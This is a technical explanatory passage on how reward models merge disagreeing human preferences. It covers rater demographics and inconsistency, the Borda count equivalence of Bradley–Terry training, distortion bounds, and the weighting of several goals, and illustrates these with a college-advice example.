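Li and colleagues also had language models such as GPT-4o answer controversial questions as a member of each group would, then compared the scores that reward models gave the answers. Answers written from a nonreligious viewpoint scored higher than those from any religious one, and answers written as a nonbinary person scored lower than those written as a man or a woman. The experiment tests how reward models score a language model's impression of each group, which may be a stereotype that real members would reject.

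The team also retrained reward models to give such paired viewpoints similar scores. For one model, the average agreement gap fell from 5.5 points to 3.1, but its score on a standard chat benchmark dropped from 91.6 to 81.8. This suggests that training a reward model to score paired viewpoints similarly can make it worse at telling good answers from bad ones.

Li and colleagues suggest that an uneven distribution of raters caused the gaps. Their audit cannot confirm this, because it compared finished models without varying the raters. Pretraining is another possible cause. Lai, Urbinati and colleagues (2026), in *The Ghost Annotator*, found that four small chat models matched some groups of people better than others when labeling harmful posts. The mismatches were similar across model families, and the researchers suspect the pretraining text caused them, though they did not test this. Ali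 and colleagues' experiment is better evidence that raters matter, because it changed whose ratings the models learned from.

### How poorly demographics predict one person's judgment

Differences between group averages can exist even when a person's background tells us little about how she will judge an answer. Ali and colleagues measured agreement within each group with Krippendorff's alpha:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

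D_o is the observed disagreement and D_e is the disagreement expected by chance, so alpha is 1 when raters agree perfectly and about 0 when they rate at random. For toxicity, alpha was 0.38 among women and 0.38 among men. It was 0.39 among liberals, 0.33 among conservatives, 0.35 among white participants and 0.44 among Black participants. If women had shared one standard of toxicity and men another, agreement within each group would have been much higher.

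Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, studied three datasets in which many people labeled the same texts as offensive or not. In one dataset, any single sociodemographic attribute explained at most 6.2% of the variation in how people labeled a text. In the other two, the maximums were 1.7% and 2.6%. Two people from the same group were at most 3.1 percentage points more likely to agree than two people from different groups. Overall agreement ranged from 63% to 71%.

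Even these small percentages can correspond to noticeable differences between groups. Suppose two groups of equal size, taken together, split evenly on whether a text is offensive. The share of variation explained by group membership is then the square of the difference between the proportions of each group that call the text offensive. A share of 6.2% means a gap of about 25 percentage points, with roughly 62% of one group and 38% of the other calling the text offensive. A share of 1.7% means a gap of 13 points. Even with the larger gap, guessing a person's label from their group would often be wrong.

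Wang and colleagues separate a judgment into three parts:

$$y_{ij} = c(x_i) + \delta(x_i, z_j) + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here y_ij is 1 if person j calls text i offensive and 0 if not, c(x_i) is the general public's average judgment of the text, δ(x_i, z_j) is the shift associated with the person's demographic profile z_j, and ε_ij is the rest of the judgment. If ε_ij has variance σ² and is independent between people, averaging the judgments of n people reduces its variance to σ²/n, but does not reduce a shift they all share.

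Their experiments fit this account. When language models predicted one person's label, adding her demographic profile and asking the model to reason about it barely changed accuracy, which was 58.8% with the profile and 58.7% without it. When the researchers averaged the predictions for everyone who had labeled a text, the same information cut the squared error from 0.191 to 0.128. Part of that gain came from better estimates of how the general public would react. These results concern offensive language, and the proportions could differ when raters choose between two pieces of advice.

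### When the rater has no settled preference

Some of the differences in raters' judgments that demographics don't explain may not reflect lasting opinions. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that developers should check whether raters' choices express stable preferences before deciding how to combine them. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people answer questions on which they have no opinion, and may answer differently a few months later.

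PRISM looked for cases where one person had scored nearly identical material twice on a 100-point scale. The two scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 of 683 pairs, or about 20%. The paper also reports that the typical participant was inconsistent on 56% of similar pairs, but that figure seems to come from a much larger set that probably includes different answers to the same prompt, which a person can reasonably score differently.

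Ghafouri and colleagues then classified 44 of the inconsistent cases in which the prompt, answer and model were identical. They attributed 25 to the rater having no real preference. For example, one person scored a simple exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In another 14 cases, they thought the rater had formed a preference on the spot, depending on what came to mind. One rater gave scores of 87 and 54 to the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it could seem either balanced or evasive. The sample is small, and the labels are the researchers' interpretations.

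Preferences formed on the spot could be a particular problem for advice on questions with several goals. A rater who has just read about student debt might favor the answer that recommends the cheap college, then choose the other answer a week later after a call with a friend who loves her job. The researchers warn that answers with both strengths and weaknesses make this kind of judgment more likely. They recommend rating each quality separately, or telling raters how to weigh the qualities if one overall verdict is needed.

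The paper also studies PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores 13 points higher on average than the less consistent half. When the researchers drew panels of five from the consistent half alone, the majority verdict changed for 18.6% of prompts. Some of this was chance, since panels from the less consistent half also changed 11 verdicts, compared with 17 for the consistent half. The consistency measure is also imperfect because it treats widely varying scores within a topic as inconsistency, although some prompts on a topic really are more harmful than others.

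Raters' age, gender, ethnicity, education, income and politics explained almost none of the differences in how consistent their judgments were. Recruiting from different groups would therefore be unlikely to make judgments more consistent, and a developer who interprets all disagreement as a clash of values would overestimate the benefit of a wider pool. Repeating a few comparisons for each rater would help identify which choices are stable. It would not reveal that one rater takes "helpful" to mean informative and another supportive, because both could apply their own definition consistently.

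### Why the pool can still matter

A reward model learns from thousands of choices, so it can pick up a tendency that is too weak to predict any single choice. If graduates are slightly more likely than other people to prefer the career-focused answer, a pool of mostly graduates will tilt the data toward that answer. More data from the same pool reduces random error but doesn't remove the tilt. Where raters are almost evenly divided, a small tilt can decide which answer gets the higher score. Under the training formula given earlier, if the primary model initially gives two answers equally often and β is 0.1, raising one answer's share of raters' choices from 48% to 52% would raise its share of the trained model's answers from 31% to 69%.

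A small pool of raters can also misrepresent the population even if its demographics are perfectly balanced. Collecting more comparisons from the same raters averages out their momentary lapses, but not their lasting personal tastes, which average out only over many raters. Suppose people's chances of preferring an answer that discusses family vary from person to person with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. A randomly chosen pool with an effective size of 18 would typically miss the population's average by about 5 points, compared with about 0.6 points for a pool of 1,000 equally active raters.

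Developers who want to serve the student well may therefore need to know more about raters than their gender or ethnicity. Two women of the same age, income and religion could still disagree about moving away from home. Asking raters how they weigh family, money and work in their own decisions would show more directly whether the pool includes people who share the student's priorities, though none of these studies tested whether recruiting on that basis leads to better advice.

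## How a reward model turns disagreement into one score

A reward model gives an answer a single score even if half the raters liked it and the other half did not. Training therefore has to merge conflicting choices into one ranking for everybody. Developers seldom choose deliberately how to merge them. The method comes with the Bradley–Terry formula, and the ranking it produces depends on who the raters are and which answers they compare.

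### Hidden context

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term hidden context for anything that affects a rater's choice but does not reach the reward model. For example, a rater's income influences which advice about college costs she finds useful, but the reward model receives only the prompt, the answers and her choice. Her mood is also hidden context, and so is the criterion she was applying if a developer mixes judgments of helpfulness with judgments of harmlessness.

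Context is no longer hidden when the prompt states it. If the student writes that her family earns little, and the raters took that into account, a reward model can learn that such prompts call for different answers. The problem arises when she leaves out her family's income, as many people would.

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical company whose chatbot helps high school students apply to college. The company asks its customers which answers they find helpful, including whether they want to read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Most customers come from high-income families and prefer other content, so training makes the chatbot mention the grant less often. This makes the answers slightly better for most users, but low-income students lose information they need to plan how to pay for college.

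### Why the scores follow the Borda count

The company never decided to favor the majority. To explain the result, Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that Bradley–Terry training ranks answers by their Borda count, named after Jean-Charles de Borda, who proposed a similar voting rule in the 18th century. An answer's Borda count is the average probability that a rater prefers it to another available answer:

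$$B(a) = \frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{b \neq a} p(a,b)$$

Here m is the number of candidate answers to the prompt, and p(a,b) is the share of raters who prefer a to b. By the theorem, answer a scores higher than answer b exactly when a has the higher Borda count.

The proof assumes unlimited data, an equal chance of comparing any two answers, and a reward model that can give each answer any score. It does not matter why the raters disagree. Training raises an answer's score when the Bradley–Terry formula predicts fewer wins than the answer really gets, and lowers it when the formula predicts too many. At the best fit, predicted and actual wins balance for every answer:

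$$\sum_{b \neq a} \sigma(r_a - r_b) = \sum_{b \neq a} p(a,b)$$

The right side is the Borda count multiplied by m − 1. Adding one half to both sides, as if each answer also tied with itself, turns the left side into f(r_a), where f(t) is the sum of σ(t − r_b) over all m answers. This function is the same for every answer and always increases with t, so an answer with a higher Borda count must have a higher score.

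This short version of the proof comes from *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey by Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), which traces the balance equation to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, by Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), showed that direct preference optimization also follows the Borda count, so skipping the reward model does not avoid the problem.

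Real reward models only roughly meet the assumptions. They learn from limited data, and because they use the same parameters for every answer, changing one score changes others. Halpern and colleagues construct a case in which a simple reward model ranks two answers in the wrong order even though every rater agrees on which is better. The number of raters per comparison may also matter. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a result that RLHF follows the majority on each pair when a single rater labels each comparison, as was usual for InstructGPT.

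### The college adviser in numbers

Suppose the chatbot can give three answers to a question about where to apply. Answer M leaves out financial aid, answer B balances aid with other considerations, and answer P is mostly about aid. High-income raters, who make up 80% of raters, value M, B and P at 10, 9 and 2 points, and low-income raters value them at 0, 8 and 10. Each rater always picks the answer she values more. The last two columns of the table show how often the primary model would give each answer after training if the fine-tuned model gave all three equally often. As before, β is the penalty weight.

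| Answer | Average value | Borda count | Fitted score | Share of answers, β = 1 | Share of answers, β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M (no aid information) | 8.0 | 0.8 | 0.97 | 66% | 98% |
| B (balanced) | 8.8 | 0.5 | 0 | 25% | 2% |
| P (mostly aid) | 3.6 | 0.2 | −0.97 | 9% | Under 0.1% |

The balanced answer has the highest average value, but M gets the highest score. If M is given instead of B, each high-income student gains one point and each low-income student loses eight. The comparisons do not reflect this difference, because a rater who slightly prefers M counts as much as one who finds M useless.

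The fitted scores also don't match the raters' choices. Under these scores, M would beat B 73% of the time and P 87% of the time, but the actual rate is 80% in both cases. The two predicted rates sum to 1.6, as the balance equation requires. No set of three scores could match all the win rates at once.

Siththaranjan and colleagues offer another way to describe this loss, using the Borda count, which replaces the value a rater places on an answer with the answer's position among the candidates. M and B are one position apart for both high-income and low-income raters, so a gap of one point has the same effect as a gap of eight.

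### What a different pool would change

Hiring more low-income raters doesn't make the scores reflect how much students value each answer. If half the raters have low incomes, each answer wins half of its comparisons and all three get the same score, even though their average values are 5 for M, 8.5 for B and 6 for P. If low-income raters become the majority, P gets the highest score, and high-income students receive an answer they value at 2.

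No mixture of these two groups puts B alone in first place. One group always prefers M to B and the other always prefers P to B, so B's Borda count stays at 0.5 whatever their shares. Yet B has the highest average value when high-income raters make up about 22% to 89% of the pool. Including raters from a wider range of incomes can therefore replace a one-sided answer with a different one-sided answer.

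The result changes if some raters put the balanced answer first. Suppose 40% of raters rank M first and P last, 40% rank P first and M last, and 20% rank B first, with half of that last group putting M second and half P second. B beats each of its rivals 60% of the time, and its Borda count is 0.6, compared with 0.45 for M and for P. If the model gives the three answers equally often before training, it gives B 43% of the time after training with β at 1, and 72% with β at 0.25.

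When a question involves several goals, what raters look for in an answer can matter more than how many income groups they come from. The 20% might be people who have had to weigh cost against career, or raters of any background instructed to reward answers that cover every goal.

Voting theorists often describe the Borda count as a rule that favors compromise. According to Halpern and colleagues, it rewards answers that many people find acceptable over those that some love and others hate, and critics complain that this helps bland options. The college example shows that a compromise everybody ranks second still need not win. In other cases, the rule favors compromise too much. Shirali and colleagues imagine three equal groups judging summaries of different lengths. One group strongly prefers long summaries, another strongly prefers short ones, and the third slightly prefers medium ones.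 The medium summary gets the highest Borda count even though it has the lowest average value.

The winner can also depend on answers that have no chance of coming first. Siththaranjan and colleagues construct a case with three answers. X is worth 10 points to 60% of raters and nothing to the rest. Y is worth 3 points to 90% of raters and 1 point to the other 10%. Z is worth 2 points to everyone. X has the highest average value, and a majority prefers it to each rival. But Y has the higher Borda count, 0.65 compared with 0.6, because 90% of raters prefer it to Z. Without Z, X would have come first.

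Shirali and colleagues found the same sensitivity in a worked example with two groups of raters. Raising one answer's share of the candidates from 2% to 4% changed which of the other two ranked higher, even with unlimited data. They also analyzed a Pew survey question that asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle. They estimated how much Republicans, Democrats and others valued each of the four options, from "very likely" to "not at all likely". The third option had the highest Borda count, but the last had the highest average value. A moderate change in how often each option appeared in comparisons changed which one had the highest Borda count.

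Raters can exploit the rule by misreporting their preferences. Suppose 40% of the college raters have low incomes. If everyone answers honestly, M wins with a Borda count of 0.6. If the low-income raters, who prefer P to B, instead choose B whenever they compare the two, B's count rises from 0.5 to 0.7 and B wins. B is worth 8 points to them, while M is worth 0. This strategy requires a group to know how others will vote, so it seems unlikely among paid raters who work separately.

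### What comparisons leave out

M would still beat B in the original pool under two other ways of counting votes. Many developers take the majority choice on each pair before training. According to Halpern and colleagues, this replaces the Borda count with Copeland's rule, which ranks answers by how many rivals they beat. M beats both of its rivals, so it wins. It also wins under Nash learning from human feedback, a method for finding a model whose answers no rival model can beat on average.

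These rules all use the same comparisons. In a second hypothetical pool, high-income raters value M at 10, B at 2 and P at 1, while low-income raters value them at 1, 2 and 3. Each group ranks the answers in the same order as before, so the comparisons are identical, but M now has the highest average value by a wide margin. No method that uses only these comparisons can distinguish the two pools. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved more generally that even unlimited comparisons are not always enough to identify the answer with the highest average value.

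Hesitation can restore some of this information. People who barely prefer one answer may choose the other on a different day, while people with strong preferences rarely do. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, give each rater her own Bradley–Terry formula:

$$P(\text{rater } i \text{ prefers } a \text{ to } b) = \sigma\big(\eta\,(u_i(a) - u_i(b))\big)$$

Here u_i(a) is the value of answer a to rater i on a scale from 0 to 1, and η (β in the paper) measures how reliably choices follow values. With the original college values divided by 10 and η at 10, a high-income rater prefers M to B only 73% of the time, and M's lead in Borda count shrinks to 0.69 against 0.62. With η at 4, B overtakes M, 0.66 to 0.63. In this model, raters who choose more consistently reveal less about how much they care.

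Gölz and colleagues measure the resulting loss with a ratio called distortion, which is the highest average value that any model could achieve divided by the average value that the trained model achieves. A distortion of 1 means no loss. In the original college example, a model that always gives M has a distortion of 8.8/8.0, or 1.1. For each training method, the researchers look for the worst case over all possible groups of users. They proved that if each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

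$$\frac{\eta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\eta}}{1-e^{-\eta}}$$

This limit is about 1.08 when η is 1, about 2.1 when η is 4, and 5 when η is 10. The proof uses a small group with intense preferences. With η at 10, suppose 9% of people value one special answer at 1 and all the others at 0, while the remaining 91% value the special answer at 0 and all the others at 0.02. The minority almost always chooses the special answer, and the majority leans very slightly toward the others, so every comparison splits 50–50. The data therefore can't be used to tell the special answer from the rest, even though it is worth about five times as much on average as any other.

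Nash learning achieves the best possible guarantee, and RLHF does worse. When training can move the primary model any distance from the fine-tuned one, RLHF's worst-case distortion is at least roughly η for large η and at most the square of the limit above. When the primary model must stay close to the fine-tuned one, this distortion can grow exponentially with η. Gölz and colleagues show this with an example in which one answer appears in most comparisons but the fine-tuned model almost never gives it. The reward model learns how the other answers fare against this one and may rank them wrongly against each other, even though the primary model will choose among them.

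Developers often have the fine-tuned model write the candidate answers, which makes such a mismatch less likely. Gölz and colleagues do not establish how badly RLHF can perform in that case. All of these bounds describe the worst case, so they do not predict the loss in an ordinary dataset.

In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) found much smaller losses in an experiment with real ratings, using the scores that 3,369 people gave to four coffees. They generated one comparison per person from these scores, trained several methods on the comparisons, and measured how much people valued the coffees each method chose. They did this for everyone together and for groups based on age, gender, coffee expertise, having children and working from home.

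Two methods that learned one mix of coffees for everyone, including Nash learning, raised the average value compared with an untrained, equal mix, but lowered it for several groups. For whichever group fared worst, Nash learning had an average distortion of 1.28, which means that the best single mix for that group would have been worth 28% more to its members. The equal mix had a distortion of 1.12, and a method that took people's groups into account had 1.08. The experiment did not test standard RLHF, and people may disagree about coffee in different ways than they do about advice. But it shows that a model can improve on average while getting worse for particular groups, as in the Pell Grant case.

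### Small leads become near-certainties

Under the training formula given earlier, a weak penalty turns a majority among raters into near-unanimity in the primary model's answers. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) reports that developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1. If the model starts out equally likely to give either of two answers, this amounts to raising the share of raters who prefer each answer to a power between 10 and 100. If 80% of raters prefer one answer and β is 0.1, the model gives that answer 99.9999% of the time.

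Slocum and colleagues attribute the loss of variety to the penalty's single weight, β, which controls both how close the model stays to the fine-tuned model and how varied its answers are. A developer who lowers β to let the model learn more from raters also makes its answers more uniform. Even if raters are nearly indifferent between two synonyms, the trained model may use one of them almost every time.

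Exaggeration can also favor a balanced answer. In the pool where 20% of raters put the balanced answer first, a β of 0.1 raises B's share to 97%. The penalty weight affects how large the leading answer's share becomes, but which answer leads depends on the pool.

The starting probabilities matter too. If the fine-tuned model gives the balanced answer 1% of the time and a one-sided answer 99% of the time, and 60% of raters prefer the balanced one, training with β at 1 raises the balanced answer's share only to 1.5%. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) calls the extreme form of this effect preference collapse and reports finding it in two small models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. A model can therefore give mostly one-sided answers even if its pool of raters was balanced.

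### Why raters disagree in practice

In the college example, income explains all the disagreement. To find out what divides real raters, *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined two datasets in which several people judged each pair of answers. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four raters each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs with three to five. Raters preferred different answers in 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs, not counting cases where everyone had at most a slight preference.

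The researchers read samples of these contested pairs and sorted the causes of disagreement into ten categories. The table lists the six most relevant to advice, and the other four concern refusals to answer. A pair could have more than one cause.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or paragraphs | 20% | 32% |
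| A prompt with more than one reasonable reading | 20% | 22% |
| Taste in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical difficulty | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in the answers | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects differences between people rather than careless rating. The categories are partly a matter of judgment, since the researchers agreed only moderately when they labeled the same pairs independently. The causes also look quite different from those in the Pell Grant case, because raters disagreed more about length and format than about whose circumstances an answer served. Preferences about length could still affect the student, because an answer that covers cost, family and career is usually longer than one that covers only career.

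Prompts with several reasonable readings are closer to her problem. If she asks which college is better without stating her priorities, one answer may assume she cares most about her career and another that she cares most about money. Raters who choose between the two answers are partly guessing what she meant, and the reward model then turns their guesses into a general preference.

Zhang and colleagues next tested whether reward models give nearly equal scores to two answers that divide raters, as they ideally would. They trained models based on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, some on the majority's choice for each pair and others on every rater's choice, and tested them on 500 new pairs from each dataset. The score gaps for pairs that divided raters were similar to those for pairs on which raters agreed, even in models trained on every rater's choice.

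The reward models also gave one answer too high a chance of winning when raters saw a tie. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, a strong reward model at the time, gave the answer it scored higher an average 84% chance of winning when raters agreed on a preference, and still 76% when most raters had called the pair a tie. Training on every rater's choice lowered the average chance on MultiPref ties from 66% to 58%. But if the primary model started out equally likely to give either answer, with β at 0.1, even a 58% chance would make it give the higher-scored answer 96% of the time.

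Later work supports part of this finding. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, point to split votes in HelpSteer3 and PersonalLLM as well as the two datasets above, although some of the votes in such datasets come from AI judges. They also explain that keeping every vote is not enough, because a Bradley–Terry model can express disagreement only by shrinking the gap between two scores. A gap of zero could mean that everyone is indifferent, or that half the raters love the first answer and half love the second. Telling these cases apart requires information beyond a single score per answer, such as an estimate of how much each answer's value varies between people.

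### The case for a single score

A chatbot usually has to give one answer without knowing who is asking, and Shirali and colleagues note that a model cannot tailor its answer to a group when the user's group is unknown. They add that a common standard may be better than personalization for matters of truth and safety. Some merging of preferences is therefore unavoidable, so the fair comparison is between a reward model and other ways of merging them.

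Maximizing average value instead could let a few people with extreme preferences outweigh everyone else, and Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to them could be dangerous. The Borda count limits their influence because it doesn't take into account how strong their preferences are. Average value also doesn't reflect how benefits are shared. Halpern and colleagues compare an answer worth 2 points to everyone with one worth 3 points to half the people and 1 point to the rest. Both average 2 points, but many people would prefer the first answer because nobody does badly.

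A single score also works well when answers differ in quality as well as in whom they suit. In a second experiment by Brodkey and colleagues, a language model playing various personas rated six explanations of why the sky is blue, two of them wrong. Nash learning again produced one mix of answers for everyone. Its average distortion for the worst-served group was 1.36, compared with 1.74 for an untrained, equal mix, which did much worse partly because it gave a wrong answer a third of the time.

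Some disagreement is error. If one answer is correct and 70% of raters recognize it, a model that matched their choices would be wrong 30% of the time, while a strongly optimized model would almost always give the correct answer. Slocum and colleagues make this point about Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data, where much of the disagreement may be random. Random error that affects every answer equally leaves the order of the scores intact. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that if such errors are also independent across answers, the Borda count ranks answers by average value.

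Error can be separated from lasting disagreement only if some raters judge the same pair twice. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) gives a formula for this:

$$D_{\text{different}} - D_{\text{same}} = \frac{\tau}{2}$$

D_different is the probability that two raters disagree about a pair, and D_same is the probability that one rater contradicts her earlier choice. τ measures lasting disagreement. It is 0 when all the disagreement is noise, and 1 when raters never change their minds and split evenly. Suppose two raters disagree 40% of the time. If each rater also contradicts herself 40% of the time, none of the disagreement is lasting. If each contradicts herself only 10% of the time, τ is 0.6, and most of the disagreement would remain no matter how carefully people rated.

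Ghafouri and colleagues suggest using such checks to give unreliable raters less weight. This could remove noise, but it could also change whose views count, because the more consistent raters in their harm study gave higher harm scores on average.

One answer can serve two groups with different interests. In the college example, the balanced answer tells students from low-income families to check whether they qualify for a Pell Grant, then discusses the colleges' other merits. High-income students lose only a few seconds reading the grant advice. A reward model that gives each answer a single score can rate the balanced answer above others if enough raters prefer answers that also serve people unlike themselves.

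## How several goals are weighed in one score

A reward model has to combine several goals into one score even if all its raters have identical values. When one answer is better for a student's career and another is better for her family, the rater has to weigh those goals against each other before choosing. The choice shows only which answer the rater preferred, so training has to infer how much each goal counts from many such choices.

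### A judgment as a weighted sum

A simple model of the rater's judgment multiplies how well an answer serves each goal by how much she cares about that goal, then adds up the results:

$$v_i(y) = \sum_k w_{ik}\, s_k(y)$$

Here s_k(y) is how well answer y serves goal k, on a scale from 0 to 1, and w_ik is the weight that rater i gives to goal k. Each rater's weights add up to 1. Raters in this model agree on how well an answer serves each goal and differ only in their weights. Xiong and Singh (2025), in *Projection Optimization*, also treat an answer's value on each objective as the same for everyone and let the importance of the objectives vary between groups.

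A standard reward model has to apply one set of weights to everyone's choices. Suppose each rater follows the Bradley–Terry formula with her own values. For two answers a and b that are close in value, the share of raters who prefer a is roughly

$$P(a \succ b) \approx \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\eta}{4}\sum_k \bar{w}_k\,\big(s_k(a) - s_k(b)\big)$$

where w̄_k is the pool's average weight on goal k, and η again measures how reliably choices follow values. Individual weights no longer appear. A pool in which everyone gives career a weight of 0.8 produces almost the same data as one in which half the raters give it 1.0 and half give it 0.6. If raters always choose the answer they value more, then with two goals the majority on each pair sides with the rater whose weight is the median. Either way, the pool's typical weights end up in the score.

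### Career and family in four answers

Suppose the model can give the student four answers. A is a thorough plan for the private college with one line about calling home, and B is an equally one-sided case for the public college. C lists a few pros and cons of each. D explains how the two goals conflict and ties its recommendation to her priorities. The table shows how well each answer serves the career and family goals, and its weighted total for three career weights, with the rest of the weight on family.

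| Answer | Career | Family | Total, career weight 0.8 | Total, career weight 0.5 | Total, career weight 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.55 | 0.28 |
| B | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.28 | 0.55 | 0.82 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| D | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

With a career weight of w, A's total is 0.1 + 0.9w and B's is 1 − 0.9w. D wins only when w is between one third and two thirds, because B beats it below that range and A beats it above. A pool of raters whose average career weight is 0.8 therefore selects A. If a difference of 0.1 in total counts as one point of score, these raters choose A over D about 77% of the time. Training with β at 0.1 would then make A outnumber D by about 160,000 to one, assuming the fine-tuned model gave both equally often before this training.

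D could still win in this pool, but it would have to score above 0.82 on both goals. A model may therefore give one-sided advice because its raters leaned toward career, because its balanced answers were mediocre, or both.

C never wins, whatever the raters' weights. A beats it when w is above 4/9, B beats it when w is below 5/9, and every weight meets at least one of these conditions. C would lose even without D, although no remaining answer would beat it on both goals. *ParetoHqD* (2025) describes the general pattern. If each answer's career value is plotted against its family value, and the best available compromises lie below the straight line between the two extremes, one of the extremes always has the highest weighted total.

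C may deserve to lose, since it doesn't help the student choose. But a rater who judges an answer by the goal it serves worst would prefer C to A, because C's lower value is 0.5 and A's is 0.1. The student might judge this way too if she could not accept a college that fails her family, however good it was for her career. A weighted total can't represent that view, because a large enough gain on one goal always makes up for a loss on the other.

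According to Xiong and Singh, nearly all earlier work on training with several objectives used weighted totals. They study a broader family of rules:

$$v(y) = \Big(\sum_k w_k\, s_k(y)^p\Big)^{1/p}, \qquad p \le 1$$

When p is 1, this is the weighted total. Lower values of p give more influence to badly served goals, and as p approaches minus infinity, only the worst-served goal counts. Even with a career weight of 0.8, D scores higher than A (0.70 to 0.63) when p is close to 0. When p is −1, C also scores higher than A (0.50 to 0.36).

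These rules also have drawbacks. If the student also mentioned wanting a good gym, scoring an answer by its worst-served goal would penalize ignoring the gym as heavily as ignoring her debt. Nonlinear rules can also make training unstable, as *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports for every nonlinear variant tested with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm.

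### One set of weights for many askers

With the pool whose career weight averages 0.8, everyone gets answer A. For a student whose career weight is 0.2, A scores 0.28, while B would score 0.82. A student who cares equally about both goals gets 0.55 from A instead of the 0.70 that D offers. D is a safer choice when the student's career weight is unknown, because students with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 would each lose only 0.12 compared with their best answer.

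A pool with varied weights can select D even if no rater weighs the goals equally. Suppose half the raters have a career weight of 0.8 and half have 0.2, and 0.1 of value is again worth one point of score. The career-minded raters choose D over A only 23% of the time, but the family-minded ones almost always do, which gives D about 61% overall. D does equally well against B. As in the financial aid example, the balanced answer benefits because raters sometimes choose the answer they value less. If they always chose the answer they valued more, D would only tie with A and with B.

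### Weights that comparisons cannot reveal

A goal's weight affects the data only when two answers differ on that goal. If both answers in every pair serve family equally well, the family term in the formula is always zero, and any family weight fits the choices equally well. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) therefore distinguish the preferences a dataset can measure from those its raters express. Their example is a dataset in which the two answers to each prompt are always both secular or both traditional, so it cannot show which kind raters prefer.

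A reward model can also predict choices poorly if two qualities nearly always occur together in its training data. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, tested this with UltraFeedback, a dataset in which a language model rated answers separately for truthfulness and for following instructions. They generated choices using a weight of 1/4 for truthfulness and 3/4 for following instructions, then trained reward models on the choices alone. In one training set, the two ratings had a correlation of 0.9. The model trained on it correctly predicted 67.6% of choices on new pairs of the same kind, but only 57.8% when answers that did well on one quality tended to do badly on the other.

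About half of that gap may come from harder test pairs, because a model trained on uncorrelated ratings also dropped from 69.3% to 64.5%. The rest suggests that the model had not learned the weights well. In the full UltraFeedback dataset the correlation is 0.63, so the problem isn't confined to artificial data. The same problem could affect advice. If thorough answers usually cover both career and family and thin ones cover neither, a reward model can predict raters' choices by favoring thorough answers, without learning how raters would trade one goal for the other.

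Attention adds a further ambiguity. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, models a choice as

$$\log\frac{P(a \succ b)}{P(b \succ a)} = h + m\,\Delta$$

where Δ is the difference in value that the rater would find if she thought it through, m is how much attention she gives to that difference, and h is a habit, such as favoring a familiar format. Xing proved that choices alone cannot separate the three. A low family weight in the fitted score might come from raters who noticed every omission and didn't mind, or from raters who cared five times as much but paid a fifth of the attention. In the first case a developer would need different raters. In the second, more time or a checklist might be enough. Collecting more data is an expensive substitute for attention, because halving m quadruples the number of comparisons needed to tell which answer is better.

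### Helpfulness and harmlessness in one dataset

Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data are a real example of conflicting criteria. Raters chose the more helpful and honest answer in half the pairs and the less harmful answer in the other half. The criterion is hidden context for a reward model trained on all the pairs, because the training data don't show which one raters used for each pair. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested whether a model could still detect the conflict.

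Their method, distributional preference learning, gives each answer a range of possible values in place of one score. In one version the model outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation s, and the probability that answer a beats answer b is

$$P(a \succ b) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_a - \mu_b}{\sqrt{s_a^2 + s_b^2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A large s allows an answer to be good by one standard and bad by another. The researchers then calculated how much of the variation in value the text itself explains:

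$$r^2 = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\mu)}{\mathrm{Var}(\mu) + \mathbb{E}[s^2]}$$

A low r² means that much of the variation comes from something missing from the model's input. A second, "categorical" version assigns probabilities to a fixed list of values.

| Training data | r², mean and standard deviation | r², categorical |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
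| Both | 0.53 | 0.41 |

Both versions detected the conflict without any label for the criterion. The value of r² depends heavily on the version, so it can be compared only within a column. Mixing the criteria also reduced the accuracy of an ordinary single-score model, which picked the more helpful answer in 68.2% of test pairs, compared with 72.6% for a model trained on helpfulness alone.

A developer could use the same check to find questions where a single score hides a conflict between goals, and the student's question might be one of them. The check would not show which goals conflicted, or whether individual raters felt torn or disagreed with one another.

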